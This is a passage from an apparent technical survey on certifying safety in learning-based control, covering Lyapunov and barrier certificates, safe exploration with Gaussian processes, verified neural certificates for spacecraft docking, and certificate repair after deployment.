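*Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) tries to restore some of the lost guarantees by replacing the recorded states with the region where a learned function $V$ is at most some constant $c$. A learned policy keeps the system inside this region. The proof of recursive feasibility is the same as Rosolia and Borrelli's, except that the controller appends the learned policy's action to the old plan instead of a recorded one. The guarantee holds if $V$ and the policy meet the required conditions throughout the region, whereas recorded runs met the corresponding condition by construction.

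Plans do not always have to end in the safe set. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) analyses a scheme, introduced by Lunardi and colleagues in 2024, that requires only one planned state, at any step, to be in a learned safe set. If the sixth state of the plan is in the set, the controller must keep the fifth state of the next plan there, then the fourth, and so on. This guarantees safety for six steps, during which the controller looks for a new plan that ends in the set. The argument again assumes an exact model and no disturbances.

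For robots that learn from demonstrations and camera images, *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) builds a safe set around the demonstrated movements. It shifts the positions of the robot's gripper around the goal, tilts the gripper by random angles, and keeps the resulting states that pass checks on the camera's field of view, recognition and the robot's low-dimensional state. This fills the gaps between demonstrations without averaging them. But the new states have no recorded successes, so their certificates are valid only if passing these checks predicts that the robot can finish the task.

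*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims for a probabilistic guarantee by combining a learned world model with conformal prediction, the method that Lin and Bansal used to correct learned value functions.

Other image-based methods, including Nakamura and colleagues' analysis inside a world model, start from failures instead of successes. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure while the robot is in use, by showing it an image. In one experiment, a robot arm swept small objects across a table with a brush while avoiding the arrangement shown in the image. Its world model was trained on 1,300 recorded runs, 1,000 of them made up of random movements. Such runs need no skilled demonstrator, an advantage over methods that learn from successes. However, like any blacklist, the filter guards only against specified failures, in this case the one in the image.

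## An inverted pendulum that enlarges its certified region

The racing car certified states by driving through them, but an agent can also certify states it has never visited if it has a model of the system and knows how wrong the model might be. The model may be accurate enough near the data already collected for the agent to prove that a new state is safe. The agent then gathers data there, which improves the model a little further out and lets the agent certify more states.

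The usual test case is the *inverted pendulum*, a pole that a motor has to hold upright. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop the pole from falling once it tilts beyond a certain angle. The deployed policy is meant to bring the pole back to upright, so the certified set is a region of attraction.

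### A function that must fall at every step

A *Lyapunov function* $v$ gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. Its *level set*

$$V(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$$

contains all states up to height $c$. If $v$ falls at every step from every state in $V(c)$ except the target, the system can never leave $V(c)$, and it converges to the target. A barrier function proves only the first of these. The condition must hold throughout the level set, because a system that starts high up will pass through states lower down, and if $v$ rose at one of those, the system could climb back out.

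The agent cannot check this condition directly, because it doesn't know exactly where each action leads. Berkenkamp and colleagues give it a rough model and use a Gaussian process to estimate the model's error. After $n$ measurements, the agent has a prediction $\mu_n(x,u)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x,u)$. They assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state is within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction for all states, actions and numbers of measurements at once.

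Let $L_v$ be a *Lipschitz constant* of $v$, which limits how much $v$ can change per unit of distance. Under policy $\pi$, the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step is then

$$v(\mu_n(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,\pi(x)).$$

If this is less than $v(x)$, then $v$ falls even under the worst plausible dynamics.

Suppose a simplified pole's state is just its tilt in degrees, and $v$ is the size of the tilt. At 10°, the model predicts a tilt of 7° after the next step, give or take 1.5°. The worst plausible result is 8.5°, so $v$ falls by at least 1.5°. At 20°, where the agent has no data, the model predicts 14°, give or take 8°. The pole would probably recover, but its tilt might grow to 22°, so the state fails the test.

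### From grid points to the states between them

A computer can test only finitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid and demand a margin at each point. If $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, the condition becomes

$$v(\mu_n(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_\Delta\,\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

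Here $L_f$ limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and action, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the policy's action can change with the state. For two neighbouring states, the first term of $L_\Delta$ accounts for the difference in $v$ after the step, and the second for the difference before it.

For the simplified pole, $L_v = 1$. Suppose that increasing the starting tilt by 1° changes the next tilt by at most 1.2°. The fall in $v$ can then differ by at most 2.2° between starting tilts 1° apart. With a grid point at every degree, no tilt is more than 0.5° from a grid point, so the required margin is 1.1°. The pole passes the check at 10° because $v$ falls by at least 1.5° there, which proves that $v$ falls by at least 0.4° from every tilt between 9.5° and 10.5°. With a grid point every two degrees, the required margin would be 2.2° and the pole would fail the check at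 10°. A finer grid certifies more states, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for Hamilton–Jacobi solvers.

A grid of this kind cannot certify the states right next to the target. If the pole loses 30% of its tilt at each step, a tilt of less than about 3.7° cannot fall by 1.1°, however accurate the model is. The method therefore needs a small region around the upright position certified by another method.

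### Fifty measurements

The experiment started from a deliberately poor model, in which the pole was too light and had no friction. The best policy for that model pushed too weakly, so it could recover the real pole only from a small region around upright, which was the first certified set.

The agent then repeated three steps. First, it adjusted its policy, a small neural network, to right the pole more efficiently, and looked for the largest $c$ for which the level set still passed the test. Next, it took a measurement at the state-action pair it was least certain about, choosing only from pairs whose worst plausible outcome was still in $V(c)$. Finally, it updated the Gaussian process. An exploratory action can be one that the policy would never choose, because the policy can bring the pole back as long as it ends up somewhere in $V(c)$.

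After 50 measurements, the certified region was clearly larger than at the start, and the new policy could in fact recover from every state in it. The new policy also righted the pole much better than the first one, and the pole never fell during learning.

The result is weaker than the theorem because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical value of $\beta_n$ too conservative and set it to 2. As with the quadrotor's 95% range, the bound then covers each state separately, but the theorem requires it to hold at all states at once.

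### Returning before going further

The pendulum's exploration rule is a form of *returnability*, meaning that the agent may enter a new state only if it can get back from there to a state already known to be safe. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed a general definition of safety along these lines in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They noted that many learning algorithms assume the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Most physical systems would break before an agent relying on that assumption had finished exploring them.

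Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applied returnability to a simulated Mars rover. The rover knows where each move leads but not the height of the ground, which it models with a Gaussian process. It may visit a new state only if that state satisfies three conditions:

- The model is confident that the state is safe.
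- The rover can reach it in one step from the current certified set.
- A path leads back to that set through states that the model is also confident about.

The third condition matters because a slope can be safe in only one direction. A real rover of this type can climb at most 30°, and Turchetta and colleagues set the limit at 25°. The rover can drive down into a crater without breaking this limit, but it cannot drive out again.

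The test used satellite terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres, with a steep hill in one corner and a crater in another. A rover that checked slopes but not whether it could return soon got stuck. Another checked that it could return but ignored slopes, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The rover with all three conditions explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A fourth rover met the same conditions but measured wherever it was most uncertain, even if the result could not enlarge the set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

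In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues define safety solely as returnability. Their agent doesn't know where its actions lead. It uses Lipschitz constants instead of a statistical model, so if it has tried an action in one state, the same action must have a similar result in a nearby state.

One simulated robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, but further out mud shortens its jumps, and beyond 9 the robot cannot move. Suppose the robot has jumped from 3 back to 0. The Lipschitz constant in this example is 3, so the same jump from 3.4 must land within $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ of 0. This is on firm ground, so 3.4 is safe. By the same argument, every position up to 4 is safe. With a matching jump on the other side, the certified set extends from −4 to 4. The robot can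 now safely land anywhere in this larger set, which certifies positions up to 4.33. Repeating the argument brings the edge closer to 4.5, but the robot needs new data to certify positions beyond that.

This guarantee holds with certainty if the Lipschitz constants are correct and no disturbance affects the robot. The method relies on exploring the edge of the set, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Both simulated robots had only one state variable. In the second test, on hilly ground, none of the methods tested certified the whole safe region within 600 actions.

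### CRABS: learning the certificate, the model and the policy together

Grids limit these methods to systems with few state variables. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, used neural networks instead. Their 2021 algorithm, CRABS, trains a model, a barrier function and a policy in turn, aiming for zero safety violations during training. Algorithms that learn about danger only from accidents cannot achieve this, and they had at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum.

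The barrier function $h$, which is non-negative in the certified set, has to meet three conditions. The starting state $x_0$ must be in the set, no failure may be in it, and the policy must never lead out of it under any plausible prediction. Luo and Ma build the first two conditions into the formula

$$h(x) = 1 - \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,g(x) - g(x_0)}\right) - B(x),$$

where $g$ is a neural network and $B$ is a handmade function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and greater than 1 in every failure state. At the start, $h$ is about $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$, so $x_0$ is in the set. In a failure state, $B$ alone exceeds 1, so $h$ is negative. This is true whatever the network learns.

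Training has to make the third condition hold. A search program looks for states in the set from which the policy might leave it, and the algorithm adjusts $h$ to remove these counterexamples. The algorithm also uses this kind of search to train the policy. An extra term in the training objective penalizes changes to $h$ that remove previously certified states from the set. To explore, the agent samples random variations on the policy's action and carries out one that the model predicts will keep it in the set. If it finds none, it uses the policy's own action.

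Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four simulated tasks, three of which reward the agent for going close to failure:

| Task | What earns reward | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Keeping a pole upright | A tilt of more than 86° |
| Tilt | Holding the pole at about 24°, the largest angle at which it can balance | A tilt of more than 86° |
| Move | Driving a cart with a pole on it far from the centre | A tilt of more than 11°, or reaching the end of the track |
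| Swing | Swinging the pole on the cart as widely as possible | A tilt of more than 86°, or reaching the end of the track |

CRABS had no violations in any of its four training runs on each task. The four other algorithms had many, often hundreds. Two of these, including Recovery RL, had received 40,000 steps of earlier data, some of it from unsafe runs whose violations were not counted. CRABS learned quickly at first and earned reasonable rewards, but SAC, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, earned more in Move and Swing. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier function with a handmade one, the agent had many violations and earned little reward.

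These are good results, but CRABS does not prove that its set is safe, and Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for a formal guarantee. The search can miss a counterexample, whereas a grid with a Lipschitz margin covers every state, as does exact verification for some neural networks. CRABS also only estimates the model's uncertainty, by training several networks on the same data and treating their predictions as the range of plausible outcomes. If all the networks make the same mistake, the agent becomes confident in a false prediction. The tasks had two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found it hard to learn sufficiently accurate models for larger systems.

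### Proposing a set and certifying it with fresh data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, obtain a provable error bound by assuming more about the system. In a *linear Markov decision process*, the probability that an action leads to any given region is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown. The agent can therefore estimate the chance of staying in a set by linear regression on the transitions it has observed. For a single step, a cautious estimate of this chance is

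$$\ell(x,u) = \hat\theta^\top \phi(x,u) - \beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

where $\phi$ contains the features, $\hat\theta$ the estimated weights, and the last term allows for the estimation error.

A computer then runs a version of the deletion algorithm for finite worlds. Each pass deletes the states where no action has $\ell \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. In the general version, every remaining state should have a policy that keeps the system in the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

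The word "should" is necessary because the computer used the data to choose the set. The error bound holds with a confidence of, say, 95% for any one set fixed in advance, but not for a set the computer picked because it looked good in the same data.

Suppose an engineer compares 100 candidate sets, and the system fails in 5% of trials started from any of them. The engineer runs 50 trials per set. The chance of seeing no failures from a given set is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so around eight sets will have a perfect record by luck. The engineer picks one of these and reports 50 successes out of 50, although the set is no better than the rest. In 50 new trials from this set, the system has a 92% chance of failing at least once.

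Hashimoto and colleagues therefore split the data. The agent uses one part to propose a larger set and an independent part to test it. Because the proposed set does not depend on the test data, the error bound applies to it as it would to a set fixed in advance. The shield adopts the new set only if every state in it passes, and otherwise keeps the old one.

Each new proposal needs fresh test data, because a set that the agent revised after seeing a test's results is no longer independent of that test. The risk of accepting a bad set also grows with each proposal. If each test had a 5% chance of accepting a bad set and the errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one in 20 proposals would be 64%. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a better treatment of repeated updates to future work.

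Collecting the test data safely is also difficult. For the data to be independent, the agent must follow a fixed policy that doesn't depend on what it has learned, so it can't use the latest shield. A policy that stays in the original certified set is safe but provides little information about the new states. Getting more information requires visiting those states before they have been certified.

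The experiment used a variant of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Going too far or too fast counted as a failure. Hashimoto and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, 30 times each with and without the shield:

| Algorithm | Runs without a violation: no shield | Runs without a violation: shield | Runs that reached the goal: no shield | Runs that reached the goal: shield |
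|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| SARSA | 9 | 30 | 23 | 20 |

The shield prevented every violation. It helped DQN reach the goal but hindered SARSA, probably because the car needs a lot of speed to get out of the valley and the shield restricts it near the limits. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the width of the error bound by hand, so the runs do not test the formal guarantee. The car's motion also may not follow the linear model exactly.

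### Where the first certified set comes from

All of these methods must start with a certified set and a way to stay in it. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a policy based on a rough model, and CRABS starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward. Hashimoto and colleagues assume an initial set and a list of safe actions for each state in it. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless without a safe place to start.

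Formally, this assumption can be very modest. A single state is enough for the rover if it can stay there. For a pendulum, textbook methods provide a controller that works close to upright. The assumption is much more demanding for a machine that has no safe resting position, such as a new aircraft, which somebody must be able to keep in the air before it can learn to fly better.

The starting set also limits how far the certified set can grow, because the agent has to certify each new state from states it has already certified. If a ridge too steep to climb separates the rover from a flat plain, the agent never certifies the plain, even though it would be safe to drive on. A second starting point on the other side would solve this, but someone would have to put the rover there.

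An error in the starting set also spreads to later states. In the jumping robot example, position 3.4 is safe because a jump from there lands somewhere between −1.2 and 1.2. If deep mud at 1 had gone unnoticed, the robot could jump back to supposedly firm ground and get stuck.

### When the confidence bounds are wrong

In the methods that use Gaussian processes, safety depends on $\beta$, which sets the width of the confidence band. If $\beta$ is too small, the agent certifies states from which it may not return, and then explores them.

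Theory can recommend very large values of $\beta$. In the formula that Turchetta and colleagues use for their proof, a 5% risk and 50 measurements give a band of more than 300 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, even if the term for the terrain's complexity is only 1. Hardly any new state could pass a safety test with a band that wide. For their experiment, they set $\beta$ to 2, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did for the pendulum.

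*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests how this shortcut affects the confidence band in SafeOpt, a related method that tunes a controller by trying only settings it predicts to be safe. According to the paper, every known implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the theoretical $\beta$ with a rule of thumb. In the paper's experiment, a computer generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, then checked whether the whole function stayed within the band for $\beta = 2$. On average, a function left the band for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The results varied greatly between functions, so the shortcut may work well on one machine and fail often on another.

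A newer formula, which gives much narrower bands than the old one, sets $\beta$ to the sum of two terms. The designer can calculate the first from the data, the noise level and the accepted risk. The second is a norm that measures how rough the unknown function is. This norm was 10 for the functions in the experiment, so the formula would have given a $\beta$ above 10.

Nobody knows this norm for a real machine, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently cannot derive a limit for it from what they know about the machine. In numerical experiments, a limit that was too low caused significant safety violations. Fiedler et al. propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a detailed simulation. The Gaussian process then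 only helps choose which setting to try next, so an error in it can waste time but cannot make an unsafe setting look safe.

Estimating the missing number from data is hard because the agent needs measurements to estimate a Lipschitz constant, but needs the constant to know which measurements are safe. *PACSBO* (2024) nevertheless estimates the norm from data during exploration, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that such an estimate is high enough with a stated probability. The guarantee then has to allow for errors in both the estimate and the confidence band.

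Some of these methods also make it hard to remove a state that was certified by mistake. In the formal version of the rover's algorithm, new data can only narrow the confidence band at each state, so a state that has passed the safety test never fails it later. Hashimoto and colleagues include an optional rule that rejects any new set that doesn't contain all of the old one, to prevent random noise from shrinking the shield. Both rules are harmless if the bounds are correct, but if the bounds are wrong, the agent may keep a dangerous state in the set even after measuring the danger. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor had no such rule, so its second update could replace an oversized set with a smaller one.

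## Spacecraft docking with a verified neural certificate

CRABS searched for states where its learned barrier function failed, but the search could miss some. For small neural networks, a program called a *verifier* can either find an input that makes the network break a given rule or prove that no such input exists. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used a verifier on a simulated spacecraft docking task, with one network trained to fly the spacecraft and another trained to serve as the certificate.

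The spacecraft has to come within half a metre of another one. Its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. It weighs 12 kg, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. The speed limit, in metres per second, depends on the distance $r$ to the other craft in metres:

$$\text{speed} \le 0.2 + 0.002054\,r.$$

The limit is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and 0.22 m/s at 10 m. At full thrust along one axis, the spacecraft reaches 0.2 m/s from rest in 2.4 seconds, so it can easily exceed the limit.

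Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 flights with each. Controllers of almost every size learned to dock, but their safety varied erratically with size. A network with two layers of 64 neurons kept the spacecraft within the speed limit on every flight, one with two layers of 32 did so on 5% of flights, and one with two layers of 200 on 92%. With 95% confidence, a perfect record over 4,000 flights rules out only failure rates above roughly one in 1,300.

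### The reach-avoid conditions

Let $I$ be the set of starting states, $G$ the goal region and $F$ the failure set, which contains the states that break the speed limit or are too far away. The certificate is a function $V$ that gives each state a number. For some constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every } x \in I,\\ V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every } x \in F,\\ V(x) - V(f(x,\pi(x))) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \notin G \text{ with } V(x) \le \beta. \end{aligned}$$

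The spacecraft starts with a value of at most $\beta$, and the value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at every step until the spacecraft reaches the goal, so the value never exceeds $\beta$ on the way. Every failure state has a value of at least $\alpha$, which is greater than $\beta$, so the spacecraft never enters one.

The spacecraft must also reach the goal. On a bounded region, $V$ has a lowest value $\psi$, so it cannot keep falling, and the spacecraft reaches the goal after at most $(\beta-\psi)/\varepsilon$ steps. For example, with $\beta = 1$, $\psi = -1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes at most 20 steps.

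The certified set contains all states with $V(x) \le \beta$, including every state the spacecraft passes through on its way to the goal. Like Berkenkamp and colleagues' Lyapunov function for the pendulum, $V$ decreases at every step, but this certificate also guarantees that the spacecraft stays out of a specified set of failure states.

### Training against counterexamples

Mandal and colleagues trained both networks together in a loop:

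1. The training program adjusts the controller and the certificate until they satisfy the conditions, with a small margin, at all the sampled states.
2. The verifier, a program called Marabou, searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the program adds several nearby states to the training data, and the loop starts again. Using only the counterexample itself might correct the network at that one point and nowhere else.
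4. If the verifier proves that no violation exists, the certificate is complete.

Marabou can do an exact search of a continuous region because each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. Once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can check linear inequalities exactly. However, there are many cases to check. The controller has 40 such neurons, and the certificate has 60, which count twice because the check compares $V$ before and after a step. This gives up to $2^{160}$ combinations. Marabou rules out most of them in large groups, but the search can still take hours.

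The model of the spacecraft's motion is linear, so it fits into this search, but the speed limit does not, because speed is the square root of a sum of squares. Mandal and colleagues therefore replaced the limit with straight-edged bounds that overestimate the speed and underestimate the distance. For example, a spacecraft moving at 0.12 m/s along one axis and 0.16 m/s along the other has a speed of 0.2 m/s, and a bound based on eight directions gives an upper bound of 0.214 m/s. As a result, the check rejects some permitted states but never accepts a forbidden one. For the same reason, the goal region in the proof is a square with sides of 0.7 m, which fits inside the original circle.

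Mandal and colleagues also made the controller easier to verify. They cut its layers from 256 neurons to 20, reduced the starting distance in training from 150 m to 5 m, and changed the reward to discourage the spiral paths that earlier controllers produced.

They had tried other proof methods on this task without success. In one, they divided the states into cells and tried to show that the spacecraft never returns to a cell it has left. This failed because slow movements near the goal produced apparent loops between cells, even when the cells were small and the controller did dock. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), did prove docking by *k-induction*, a method that reasons over several consecutive steps, but this also required training the controller for that purpose.

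### Filtering and composition

The basic loop rarely finished within its limit of 12 hours, so Mandal and colleagues added two techniques.

*Filtering* hard-codes the certificate's value in the goal region and the failure set. A few lines of code return −10 for states in the goal region and 1.2 for states in the failure set, with $\beta$ set to 1. The program uses the network only for other states. The condition on the failure set then holds automatically, and the network no longer has to learn the sharp edges of these regions.

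*Composition* splits the journey into stages. Suppose a first controller can dock from anywhere within a small square. A second controller can start further out, and its goal is any state that the first controller's certificate covers. When the spacecraft reaches such a state, the first controller takes over. A predictive safety filter uses its terminal set in the same way. Each new certificate has to cover only the journey from one stage to the next, and the spacecraft docks after finitely many stages.

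Mandal and colleagues ran the loop five times for each starting square. The table shows how many runs produced a verified certificate:

| Starting square (distance from centre to side) | Basic loop | With filtering | With filtering and composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not needed |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
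| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Successful runs with filtering alone took between 25 minutes and 2.7 hours. The largest composed certificate has five stages and covers a square of 22 by 22 metres. Mandal and colleagues give its total time as a little over nine hours, which is hard to reconcile with their table of results. If each entry in the table is the time for one stage, the fastest runs add up to almost 15 hours.

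### What the verifier proves

The verifier proves inequalities about two networks and one set of equations over a bounded region. If the equations describe the real spacecraft exactly, it will dock safely from every certified state, but the verifier cannot check whether they do. The equations are a linear approximation of orbital motion in two dimensions. They assume that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force and that the controller receives the exact position and velocity.

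The proof leaves little room for error in these assumptions. Mandal and colleagues set the required fall, $\varepsilon$, to 0.0000001, which is about the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in a computer's single-precision arithmetic. A slightly weak thruster could cancel a fall that small, and the spacecraft might then drift out of the certified set. A larger $\varepsilon$ would leave more room for error but would be harder to satisfy.

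The small $\varepsilon$ also makes the deadline useless in practice. If the lowest value of $V$ outside the goal were 0, the theorem would allow 10 million steps, but most simulated controllers docked in 50 to 60.

The spacecraft also starts at rest in every starting state, so the starting states are more limited than the size of the square suggests. The certified set includes the moving states on the way to the goal, but a spacecraft that arrives in the square at some other velocity may be outside the set. The conditions apply only at the controller's time steps and do not require the spacecraft to stay in the goal region after reaching it.

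### From four state variables to thousands

Verification has since become much faster. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a verifier that researchers now use to certify Lyapunov and barrier functions for larger networks. Other work extends certificates to more kinds of system. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers networks of systems that affect one another, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers systems with random disturbances. For the latter, if the certificate's value is at least 100 throughout the failure set and the certificate meets the other conditions, the system has at least a 99% probability of reaching the goal before it fails.

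In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified the largest systems, including one with 13,659 state variables, which took 13 minutes. Their method works for *monotone* systems, in which raising any state variable or disturbance now can never lower any state variable later. Road traffic can behave this way, when extra cars on one stretch of a motorway never reduce the number on another. The method also requires that if a state is a failure, every state with equal or higher values is a failure too, as is the case when failure means too many cars on some stretch.

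In a monotone system, one simulation can bound the outcomes from a whole box of states. Suppose two stretches of road each hold between 20 and 22 cars. If a simulation that starts with 22 cars on each and the heaviest possible inflow ends with 21 on each, no other starting point in the box can lead to more than 21 on either.

The certificate $B$ is also monotone, with low values in the certified set and high ones in the failure set. Let $\underline{x}$ be the lowest corner of a box and $\bar{x}$ the highest. In its simplest form, the condition that keeps the system in the set where $B(x) \le \delta$ is

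$$B(\underline{x}) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(\bar{x})) \le \delta.$$

If any state in the box is in the set, so is the lowest corner. The condition then guarantees that the successor of the highest corner is in the set, and the successor of every other state in the box has an equal or lower value. The computer therefore checks only two corners of each box. It needs only a simulator that it can run from any state, not the system's equations.

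In the general version, the condition looks several steps ahead, so fewer boxes are enough. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables, provided that the number of boxes does not grow with it. Their results, averaged over ten runs, include:

| Simulated system | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
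| Population model | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Two older methods, one based on counterexamples and the other on Lipschitz constants, solved the two-variable population model, but neither finished the three-variable version within 12 hours.

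These results do not make the docking problem 3,000 times easier, because the method proves only that a system avoids failure, while the spacecraft also has to reach a goal. The docking model is also not monotone, because a higher velocity along one axis lowers the acceleration along the other. Its failure set has the wrong shape for the method, since the spacecraft can be too far away in any direction. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can in principle become part of a larger monotone one, but they experiment only with systems that are already monotone.

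The low number of queries also depends on the condition covering enough steps. For the traffic system with 1,000 variables, it covers 50,000 steps. A traffic example with only two variables and a single step required 103,000 boxes.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

All these certificates apply to a fixed failure set. If someone parks a truck on a robot's route, states that were safe become failures. Training and verifying everything again could take hours, even though most of the state space has not changed.

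Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, replace only the part of the certificate around the new obstacle. They use a barrier function $B$ with the opposite sign from the earlier ones, so the certified states have $B(x) \le 0$ and the failures $B(x) > 0$. The function must satisfy

$$B(f(x,\pi(x))) \le \lambda B(x)$$

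for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so a value that is zero or negative can never become positive.

The program draws a box around the obstacle, usually extending it on each side by twice the obstacle's width. An obstacle between 2 and 3 m along an axis gets a box from 0 to 5 m. Outside the box, the old policy and certificate stay in force. Inside, the program tries up to three kinds of repair, starting with the cheapest:

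- **Change the certificate's last layer.** The last layer of the network multiplies a list of computed features $\phi(x)$ by weights $w$, so $B(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$. If the features and the policy stay the same, each condition at a given state is a linear inequality in $w$. The program writes down these inequalities for a grid of states, with a Lipschitz margin for the states in between, and solves them as a linear program.
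- **Change the policy as well.** If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, the program measures by how much the best ones fail. It adjusts the policy to reduce this amount and solves for the weights again.
- **Train both networks again inside the box.** The program does this if the cheaper repairs run out of time.

Finally, the program calculates which states the system can be in when it enters or leaves the box. It uses these states to check that a system crossing the border from the set certified by either the old or the new certificate always lands in the set certified by the other.

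Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated systems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another. It repaired the certificate every time. The table compares it with training everything again:

| System | First obstacle: repair | First obstacle: full retraining | Third obstacle: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 29 s |
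| Pendulum | 932 s | failed | 86 s |

From the second obstacle on, full retraining did not succeed within its two-hour limit on any of the four systems. Later repairs were faster because the program could start from the previous repair, shifted and stretched to fit the new box. Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining in the cases where retraining succeeded. There were only three such cases, with speed-ups ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original policies had earned before the obstacles were added.

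The size of the box affects whether a repair is possible and how long it takes. For the mountain car's third obstacle, a box at 60% of the usual margin left too little room for a repair. At 80% and 100%, changing the last layer was enough and took 8 to 12 seconds. At 140%, the program had to retrain both networks, which took 403 seconds.

Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that checks every action during operation. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573 seconds. The repaired system succeeded on every run and the shielded one on 97% of them. Repair therefore suits obstacles that stay in place, while a shield makes more sense for an obstacle that soon disappears.

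The comparison does not address what the machine should do during a repair. The pendulum's first repair took more than 15 minutes, and until it finished, the old certificate was wrong near the obstacle. A warehouse robot can stop and wait, but an aircraft would need a backup policy that is safe despite the obstacle. Even a finished repair may not help a machine that is already too close to turn away, because the theorem covers only runs from the original starting states. The method also relies on a perception system to report the obstacle's position correctly, and Lv and colleagues do not address errors in perception or in the model.

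### Certifying a set of policies

Retraining a neural network policy for a new task is dangerous because it changes the same weights that produced safe behaviour on the old one. Even a small update can invalidate a certificate that applies to one particular policy.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, deal with this by certifying a set of policies in advance. A policy network is a list of numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Their method finds a range around each number such that every network within these ranges is safe on the old task. The result is a box of parameters,

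$$\{\theta' : \theta - a \le \theta' \le \theta + a\},$$

where $a$ contains a separate width for each parameter. It is a whitelist of policies instead of states.

The designer must first supply a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to a failure at the next step. A program uses the rule to list every state that has at least one unsafe action. In each of these states, the network's highest-rated action must be safe.

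The method checks this by adding up the probabilities that the network assigns to the safe actions. Suppose three actions are safe and one is unsafe. If the safe actions have a total probability above 3/4, at least one of them must be above 1/4, while the unsafe action is below 1/4. The most probable action is therefore safe. With $m$ safe actions, the total must exceed $m/(m+1)$. Any policy that passes this test is safe, though some safe policies may fail it.

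To test the whole box at once, the program passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and its input is 2, their product lies between 1.4 and 1.8. This gives a lower bound on the total probability of the safe actions that holds for every policy in the box. The program then enlarges the box as much as it can without failing the test.

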